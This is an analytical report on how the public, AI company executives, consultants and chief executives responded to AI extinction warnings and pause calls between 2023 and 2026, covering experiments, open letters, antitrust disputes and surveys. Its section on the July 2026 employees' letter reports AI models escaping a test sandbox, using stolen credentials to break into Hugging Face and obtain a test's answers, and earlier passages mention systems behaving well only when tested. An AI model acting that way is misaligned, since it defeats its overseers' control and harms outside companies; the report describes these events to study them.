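In more recent work in the same journal, "misalignment" refers to something people can observe. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, presented 349 employees with a hiring decision in which an AI system's recommendation could contradict the company's stated policy. This differs from the meaning in AI safety, because the system might be doing exactly what its developers intended while the company says something else in public.

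Employees who saw a contradiction were more likely to feel that the company had broken an unwritten promise. That feeling reduced their trust in the system's integrity and their willingness to follow its recommendation. The reaction was stronger among people who considered the AI less opaque and also depended on whether the stated policy put performance or diversity first.

The result is mildly encouraging about human oversight, since people relied less on a system once they had noticed a problem. In *Partner or Rival?*, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026) found something similar in an experiment with 432 employees. The more sharply an AI system's recommendation conflicted with their own judgement, the more cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs) they felt. Participants in both experiments could see the disagreement. If a system recognised tests and behaved as expected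 during them, its supervisors would see no disagreement to react to.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People's opinions are direct evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes, though they cannot show whether a system is aligned. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk, quotes this line to dispute it. Some advisers to companies have also claimed that talk of extinction is a distraction.

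The claim that extinction talk distracts people means that hearing it causes them to give less attention to present harms. To test this, researchers need a comparison group that did not hear the warning. The example of a regulator that discusses extinction and neglects biased hiring software is not enough, because the regulator might have neglected the software anyway.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made this comparison in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment they randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its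 benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised this question might mix up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

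| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

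The significance results in the table are adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three of 69 tests would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just missed the adjusted threshold (P = 0.051). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random from each category. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect on public opinion is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible, since the simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

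In February, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. This fits the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, that one worry about AI tends to increase others. The post also concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than the experiments can establish. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

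Participants in every group also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential harm, and more likely to do so. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, existential warnings are unlikely to displace these more immediate worries.

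### Why managers might respond differently

A result about the public's worries may not hold for a company's priorities. Survey respondents can give every risk the highest score, but a manager who spends more on one risk usually has to spend less on something else.

A warning about extinction can reduce or increase the attention a company gives to present harms, depending on whether its total attention to AI grows. Suppose a board committee spends 60 minutes a quarter on AI, all of it on present harms such as biased hiring and leaked data. After reading the extinction statement, the members decide to give 15 minutes to loss of control. If the meeting stays the same length, present harms lose a quarter of their time, even though no member has become less worried about them. If the chair extends the discussion to 90 minutes because of the statement, present harms gain 15 minutes.

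Other differences between companies and the public could make distraction more or less likely. The law already requires companies to deal with some present harms, such as discrimination in hiring, which protects part of the budget. Most companies also do not train frontier models, so their managers may decide that they can do nothing about extinction and leave their spending unchanged. Finally, the public experiments measured opinions right after people read five headlines, whereas a board might hear warnings for years.

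The same gap exists for governments and research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

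None of these experiments gave managers or directors a warning about extinction and then measured what they did about present harms. MIT's experiment with the supposed AI team member Alex-3 recruited managers and executives, but it measured how closely they checked documents.

To test whether extinction talk distracts managers, researchers could recruit those who control spending on AI risk and randomly assign them to one of four briefings of equal length: the extinction statement alone, an explanation of how developers could lose control of a system, a report on present harms, or neutral technology news. Each manager would then divide a budget between bias audits, data protection, fraud prevention, tests for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and faster adoption of AI. Half the managers would have a fixed budget, and the rest could ask for more money at the expense of other departments.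 The researchers could provide some of the services managers chose, so that the choices had real consequences, and compare the agendas of the managers' actual meetings six months later.

With 800 managers, about as many participants as in the MIT experiment, each of the eight groups would have 100, giving about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups. If the extinction statement reduced spending on present harms only when the budget was fixed, the cause would be the budget, and a company could avoid the problem by funding the new work separately. If that spending fell even when managers could ask for more money, the critics would be right about distraction, at least in business. Comparing the statement with the fuller explanation would also show whether managers spend differently once they know how a loss of control could happen.

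## How companies and their advisers answered the calls to pause in 2023 and 2026

No experiment has yet shown how managers respond to warnings about AI, but companies and their advisers have twice had to respond in public. In March 2023 the pause letter called on laboratories to halt frontier training for six months. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help create the means to slow AI development.

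### Two chief executives and the pause letter

Within days of the 2023 call to pause, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, was asked in a podcast interview why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports his reply: "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

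Pichai thought it possible that AI would destroy humanity, and he favoured regulation. He objected only to the proposed pause, saying that it would need governments, but he did not ask them to act. The letter had already addressed this objection by calling on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded in April at an event at MIT. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reported that he also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5. A short pause might therefore have had little effect on the company at that moment, though he did not commit to one.

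Altman had a point, because the letter set its threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without explaining how to measure power. But his own company, OpenAI, had already suggested a measure in February 2023, when it wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used for new models. Altman could have offered this as the missing detail. Instead, less than seven weeks after the MIT event, he signed the extinction statement, which, as Meyer observed, was hardly more nuanced.

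### What managers read

The pause would not have affected most companies' software, so anyone writing about the letter for managers had to decide whether managers had any reason to act on it.

The consultancy BCG published an interview that spring with Steven Mills, its chief AI ethics officer. The introduction describes the letter as a call to halt "the development of generative AI models", which include many small systems that the proposed pause would not have covered. Mills said people were confusing ChatGPT with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that discussion of AGI was distracting them from present risks such as leaks of confidential information and disputes over intellectual property. He gave no evidence of this distraction, and Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign of it among the public.

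Mills thought a pause would fail because every country would have to join, and even then private groups could continue. He mentioned a surprisingly advanced model that researchers had built for a few hundred dollars, probably Stanford's Alpaca. Alpaca was adapted from a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense. Cheap adaptations make it hard to control how people use AI, but they do not show that a small group could train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

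The interviewer then asked whether companies that *use* generative AI should pause. The letter had not proposed this, and Mills rejected the idea. He urged companies to keep experimenting while teaching all their staff about the risks, checking their suppliers and telling employees which uses were acceptable. But he agreed that they should delay some uses until they knew how to make them safe.

Mills argued that more companies should experiment with the models, partly because the models have hidden capabilities. Hidden capabilities could equally be a reason to pause until developers can find them before release.

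Some trade magazines moved more quickly from the proposed pause to questions of investment and adoption. My TechDecisions, a magazine for IT managers, said the Future of Life Institute wanted technology firms to "pump the brakes on generative AI investments", though its next sentence described the demand correctly. In The Drum's *Marketing experts respond to proposed AI pause* (2023), Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute shared some of the letter's concerns but considered a universal pause unrealistic. He expected existing tools to transform marketing even if development stopped.

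The fullest account of the danger appeared in a magazine for purchasing managers. In *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems*, Stern (2023) reported on a webinar whose three speakers included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark said it was no exaggeration to worry about human extinction or disempowerment by 2032. Russell wanted an indefinite pause and compared AI to sandwiches, which must meet safety standards before going on sale.

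Stern described the scale of the danger and the proposed remedy, but not why a capable system might act against people. The third speaker, the head of the forecasting company Metaculus, named terrorism and incorrect use as the biggest risks. Stern also widened the letter's demand from the development of AI systems to include their "release". She gave purchasing managers no advice, which is less useful than BCG's approach but arguably more faithful to the letter, because a buyer of office software has little influence over frontier training.

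SiliconANGLE published *AI's existential risks* in 2025, two years after the letter. It is a guest article for chief information officers by Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which supplies AI governance software. He wrote it after a customer asked him for a presentation on existential risk. Koshiyama attributes the risk to systems that pursue goals that conflict with human values, and warns that oversight may stop working once AI can improve itself. He recommends explainable systems, AI governance, sensible regulation and a company "kill switch".

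Koshiyama's proposals do not fit the danger he describes. If AI can make oversight obsolete, it can probably make a kill switch obsolete too, and a switch in one company's data centre has no effect on a laboratory elsewhere. Koshiyama, whose company sells a governance platform, also promises that governance can help companies "speed AI deployments".

| | BCG interview | Stern's article | Koshiyama's article |
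|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Careless use of generative AI | Progress faster than safety work; terrorism and misuse | Objectives that conflict with human values |
| Mechanism | Staff paste secrets into a chatbot or publish its errors | Barely explained | Self-improvement that defeats oversight |
| Scale | One company | Human extinction | Human survival |
| Remedy | Training, rules for staff, checks on suppliers | A pause until developers can show safety | Governance and a switch inside the company |

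All three are reframings by the four-question test, but BCG's replaces every part of the argument, while Koshiyama's mainly replaces the remedy. None of these texts turned the proposed halt in frontier training into advice that companies should slow their own use of AI. They either left a halt to laboratories and governments or dropped the idea in favour of rules for continued use. Five texts are too few to show how common this was, and BCG and Holistic AI both had a commercial interest in clients continuing to adopt AI.

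### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Like the boat-racing agent, they pursued a high score in a way nobody intended, but this time they compromised a real company's security. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing.

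About a week later, on 28 July, employees of several laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

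A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced an early count by employer, which compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

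| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signatories were a small minority of these companies' staff, but they were unusually senior, and nearly half worked for one company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment.

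The new request was much more modest than the old one.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Employees' letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Laboratories, or governments if they failed | The American government, with other countries |
| What they should do | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Develop tools that could slow development |
| When | Immediately, for at least six months | Now for the tools; no date for a slowdown |
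| Why | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | AI research that accelerates beyond human control |

Some news organisations reported the request for a means of slowing AI development as a request to slow it. Hadas Gold's report for CNN was titled *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and a Deseret News columnist summarised the demand as "Slow down the development of AI models". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly explained that the signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause.

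The wording made it easier for people with different views to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack other companies today or machines that replace humanity later. The blogger thought the ambiguity was deliberate and approved of it, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The employees' letter proposed a remedy, which the extinction statement had not done, but it did not say how severe the risks were.

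The employees' letter slightly changes the loss-of-control argument by attributing the danger to the speed of progress, without mentioning goals that developers never intended. Some signatories explained in their own comments how control could be lost. One from Google DeepMind wrote that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". This comment describes the alignment problem more precisely than either public text of 2023 does.

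### Why a laboratory might not slow down alone

By 2026, Pichai's question about what happens if others carry on had become the industry's standard explanation for not pausing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

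Suppose two laboratories can each race or slow down. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for them, with laboratory A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows, A scores 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A scores 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and score 3, when they could have scored 6 by both slowing. A promise to slow down does not help unless someone can enforce it.

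This version leaves out the danger that worried the employees. Suppose any race has a probability *q* of ending in a disaster in which both laboratories score zero. If B slows, A can expect 8(1 − *q*) from racing, which is less than 6 when *q* is above 25%. A would then prefer to slow down if B does too. It would still race if B raced, because slowing alone would leave A behind without removing the danger.

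A laboratory that believes the risk is this high needs reassurance about its rivals more than penalties, so inspectors who could confirm that nobody was racing might be enough. A laboratory that thinks the risk is low could sign the same letter, but it would want to cheat even under inspection and would need a binding limit.

Competition does not rule out every unilateral pause. Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents escaped a sandbox again. However, a pause of uncertain length after an embarrassing incident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead for a year.

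### From an essay to a lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay with a plan for slowing AI development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) outlines its main proposals. Laboratories would let outside evaluators work in their offices with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. The leading companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from democratic governments. Agreements with China and other authoritarian states might begin with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Amodei thought a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder to negotiate.

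Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and so reducing the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs cite the exchange of 12 September as their main evidence and treat the July letter as an earlier stage of the same coordination.

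The plaintiffs object to an agreement among the companies. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Amodei had proposed this kind of coordination as a way to prevent extinction.

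### How slowing down can restrain trade

The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It exists partly to keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if they kept prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other, which benefits drivers. If the stations agreed to keep prices high, they would gain at the drivers' expense. An agreement to pause would likewise free the AI laboratories from their dilemma, but it might hurt people who want better AI next month.

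An agreement between companies to delay a product can harm customers even if it doesn't fix prices. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and an agreement delays a better model from January to July, she pays $120 for six months of the older one. The subscribers' accusation concerns slower innovation, as did the American government's accusation in the 1960s that car makers had conspired to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The government's case ended in a settlement that prohibited such an agreement.

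Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends that regulators promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

Even the rule of reason may not protect a slowdown, because courts applying it count only benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.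 A laboratory that defended a slowdown because it might save humanity would be making a similar argument about a far larger danger.

Narrower cooperation would be easier to defend. Laboratories could share a method for detecting sandbox escapes and still compete to build the best model, and customers might trust all their products more. An agreement not to train models above a certain size is much closer both to what the law forbids and to the pause letter's proposal.

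The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement exists. Executives who post similar opinions on the same day may not have promised each other anything, and courts expect more than parallel behaviour. The July letter is weak evidence by itself because it was a request to the government, and American law gives rivals broad freedom to make such requests together.

### The request for a waiver

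Amodei had foreseen the difficulty in his essay, writing that the government did not need to take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

The legal uncertainty was real and predated the essay. In 2000 the American competition authorities published guidelines on how rivals could work together, but they withdrew the guidelines without a replacement in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, complained about this when it asked for new guidance on AI safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had described the laboratories' legal worries in November 2025 and quoted a request from Anthropic for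 guidance on safety coordination.

The idea had some support in Congress. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. By September the idea's prospects looked worse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside the law, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

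In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition experts whether existing law could distinguish real safety cooperation from illegal restraint, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Chamber's *The Prompt Report* (2025) says the panel included former senior enforcers from seven administrations.

Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse, companies would soon ask them to accept other social goals. In the published answers, only one expert was open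 to an exemption, asking for either that or guidance.

The Chamber published the answers without names and did not report how many people replied, so they are informed opinions and not a survey of the profession. The Justice Department could fairly easily approve a shared test for dangerous behaviour in a business review letter, but it would have much more trouble approving a limit on the speed of AI progress, because the harm to competition would be the purpose of the agreement.

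One expert opposed an exemption because developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety, and preferred regulation in advance. This answer fits the pause letter better than Amodei's plan does. A law that limited frontier training would bind every company without any agreement between them. Pichai told interviewers in 2023 that a pause required governments, and competition law gives his view some support for this kind of limit.

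### Public positions and private motives

Critics soon questioned why the companies wanted an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360 reported that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from existing law (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

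Accounts differ on how broad the requested exemption is. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 describes approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Without seeing the terms, nobody can tell whether an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition, as some suspect. Expensive safety standards could keep new companies out, and a general freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage, but a limit on only the most advanced models would let smaller rivals catch up.

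A company might also ask for more legal protection than it needs. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the laboratories already have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. If he is right, Altman's reply was more accurate, and a laboratory would have a poor excuse for doing nothing while it waited for an exemption.

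Public statements are weak evidence of motive. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees, so either a frightened executive or a cynical one could make it. Actions that a company takes alone are better evidence. Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI, which had been preparing to sell shares to the public, said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Even these actions have other explanations, because a company whose models have just broken into another business has legal and commercial reasons to look careful.

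News reports are good evidence of what executives said, when they said it and whether their positions changed. Altman criticised a pause in 2023, but in July 2026 he said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The reports cannot show whether he had become more worried, had more to gain from a slowdown, or both. They also leave out what the executives said to each other privately and what their boards were told. The subscribers' lawsuit might reveal some of this, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents if their case survives the early stages.

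## What surveys of chief executives and directors found

Few executives outside the AI industry responded publicly to the calls for a pause. But pollsters have questioned hundreds of them about AI since 2023. Most run companies that buy AI systems rather than train them. One poll included a direct question about whether AI could destroy humanity.

### Fifty chief executives at Yale

In June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management held an online summit on AI and polled the chief executives who attended. The 119 who responded included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola and Zoom. Egan, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, published the results for CNN, and paraphrased the main question as whether AI has the potential to destroy humanity five to ten years from now. The executives gave these answers:

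- 8% said it could happen in five years.
- 34% said it could happen in ten years.
- 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

The 42% in the headline is the sum of the first two groups, or about 50 people. If Yale had drawn 119 names at random from all chief executives of large companies, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 119) ≈ 0.089,

or about nine percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly lie anywhere from 33% to 51%.

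Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, noted that the Yale summit was by invitation, so the poll did not draw on a random sample of executives. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, count 200 chief executives at the event, so about 81 gave no answer. The worried share of those attending could therefore range from 25%, if all 81 thought AI could never destroy humanity, to about 66%, if all 81 thought it could. The margin of error does not cover this uncertainty or the difference between Sonnenfeld's guests and other executives.

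The setting may also have affected the answers. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post, lists Sam Altman among the participants and reports that the summit's theme mentioned "Vague Threats, Hopes, and Hype". People who accept an invitation to discuss AI may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than their peers.

### What "has the potential to" means

An executive who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two could both truthfully say that AI has the potential to destroy humanity. The poll result would be 42% whether the 50 worried executives all had the smaller figure in mind or the larger one. If the other 69 thought the chance was zero, the average probability across the group would be about 0.04% in the first case and 21% in the second.

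The answers had other problems. The reported percentages add up to 100%, so they include nobody who expected the danger in 30 years or did not know. The last answer also combined a forecast with a feeling, although someone might think extinction possible and not worry about it.

The reported question also left out how AI might destroy humanity, so an executive thinking of an engineered pandemic and one thinking of a system nobody could switch off would have given the same answer. The poll captured only the scale, which was one of the four parts of the original argument.

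Yale separately asked whether people overstate the potential catastrophe of AI. According to Egan, 42% said yes and 58% said no. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 executives must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that people don't overstate the danger. They may have understood "catastrophe" as something smaller than extinction, or answered quickly.

Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* gives the opposite split, with 42% believing that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% disagreeing. If that is correct, the two sets of answers could match perfectly. CNN received the results from Yale, which slightly favours Egan's account, but the disagreement between the two reports is a reason not to rely heavily on this question.

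Some newspapers overstated the main result. Within days, The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) reported that a large number of executives believed AI "will destroy humanity", and its subheading described 42% as a "vast majority".

The same executives were enthusiastic about AI as a business, and 87% did not think people overstated its opportunities. At least 34 of the 50 worried executives must have been in that 87%, again assuming that everyone answered both questions. Sonnenfeld and Tian's article, published a week after the summit, is mostly about how companies were using AI, from pricing insurance to forecasting demand in shops. They urged readers to move beyond both the optimists' hype and "alarmist fatalism". Sonnenfeld had told CNN that the extinction result was "pretty dark and alarming".

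### Later polls treated AI as a business risk

Yale does not appear to have published a repeat of the extinction question, so nobody can tell whether the worry has grown among the executives it invites. Its later polls covered other subjects:

- In 2024 it asked about the regulation of social media, according to Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*. The investor Roger McNamee advised executives at that event "to pause", but he meant that they should delay adopting AI.
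- In June 2025 it asked whether hype had led to overinvestment in AI, and 60% said it had not, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In September 2025 it asked 70 executives about White House policies, including tariffs, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025).

The Conference Board, a business research organisation, asks the heads of large American companies about risks every quarter. In February 2026, 60% of 142 chief executives named "AI or new technology" as a top concern, up from 53% three months earlier. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) says this was the first time AI had led the list since the Conference Board began asking the question in 2024. CIO Dive put its lead over geopolitical instability at one percentage point, a difference of one or two respondents.

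The answer "AI or new technology" can cover many different worries about AI. CIO Dive described two of them. A company that invests too little may fall behind its rivals, and one that invests too much may earn a poor return and anger its investors. A chief executive with either worry would choose the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI systems. In the next quarter's survey, 56% expected AI to have only a moderate impact on their industry, according to Constellation Research's *CEO confidence tanks in Q2, but capex plans steady*. That expectation fits a worry about investment better than a worry about human survival.

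These polls include company directors less often. The executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles surveyed them together with chief executives for its *2026 CEO & Board Confidence Monitor*. Economic uncertainty remained the most significant issue they expected to face, but AI was the fastest-growing concern, up 18 points in a year. The firm attributed the rise to AI's growing effect on strategy, operations and risk management. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), finance chiefs were most concerned about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks.

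By autumn, cybersecurity was the AI-related concern that chief executives named most often. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reported that 94% of the 131 chief executives surveyed listed it among their top AI-related concerns. The survey ran from 21 September to 5 October, when the dispute over Amodei's essay was in the news and two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

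That incident was a failure of alignment as well as security. An executive who feared a repeat and one who feared criminals using chatbots would probably both answer "cybersecurity".

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked 400 American chief executives for more detail. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 78% said AI-powered social engineering (tricking employees) and targeted attacks were a reason for spending more on security, and 76% named AI-assisted malware or phishing, which are also malicious uses of AI. In addition, 73% named data and privacy risks from their own AI agents. This is closer to the alignment problem, but an agent can leak data through a simple error or because an outsider has deceived it.

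KPMG sells security services, and its American chief executive, Tim Walsh, described old computer systems as a "multi-billion dollar business opportunity". This gives the firm a reason to ask about threats that its clients can pay someone to reduce, though it does not make the answers false. Those threats do not include loss of control over a laboratory's newest model.

Of these polls, only Yale's, from 2023, has a published result about the destruction of humanity, and none has one about loss of control. Executives cannot report a worry that a survey does not list, so the later results are not evidence that executives have stopped thinking about extinction, or that they ever thought about it much without being asked.

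### What 272 specialists said

A research group with ties to a business school did ask about such risks, but it surveyed specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries who worked on AI risk in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research.

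The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, but the experts rated the severity of only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 ratings.

For each risk, each specialist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who thought a catastrophe possible but unlikely could give it two points, which avoids the main fault of the Yale question. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

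The specialists did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new protections against AI risks, then assuming that they would make practical and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new protections | Practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
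| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10% without new protections, and five did with them. All 24 stayed at or above 5% even with the protections. Adding these figures together could count the same event more than once, because the risks overlap.

The study's list of the five most severe risks includes false information but not misalignment, even though the specialists gave false information a lower probability of catastrophe (12.8%) than misalignment. The list ranks risks by average severity, which also counts moderate harms, and the specialists evidently expected more of those from false information. Anyone who read only the top five could conclude that misalignment was a minor concern.

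Part of the loss-of-control argument also appears under the name "dangerous capabilities", which Saeri and colleagues define to include deception, situational awareness and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. They list misaligned systems as one way these capabilities could cause mass harm. The risk at the top of the table therefore includes some of the danger that the 2023 warnings described, along with a good deal of deliberate misuse.

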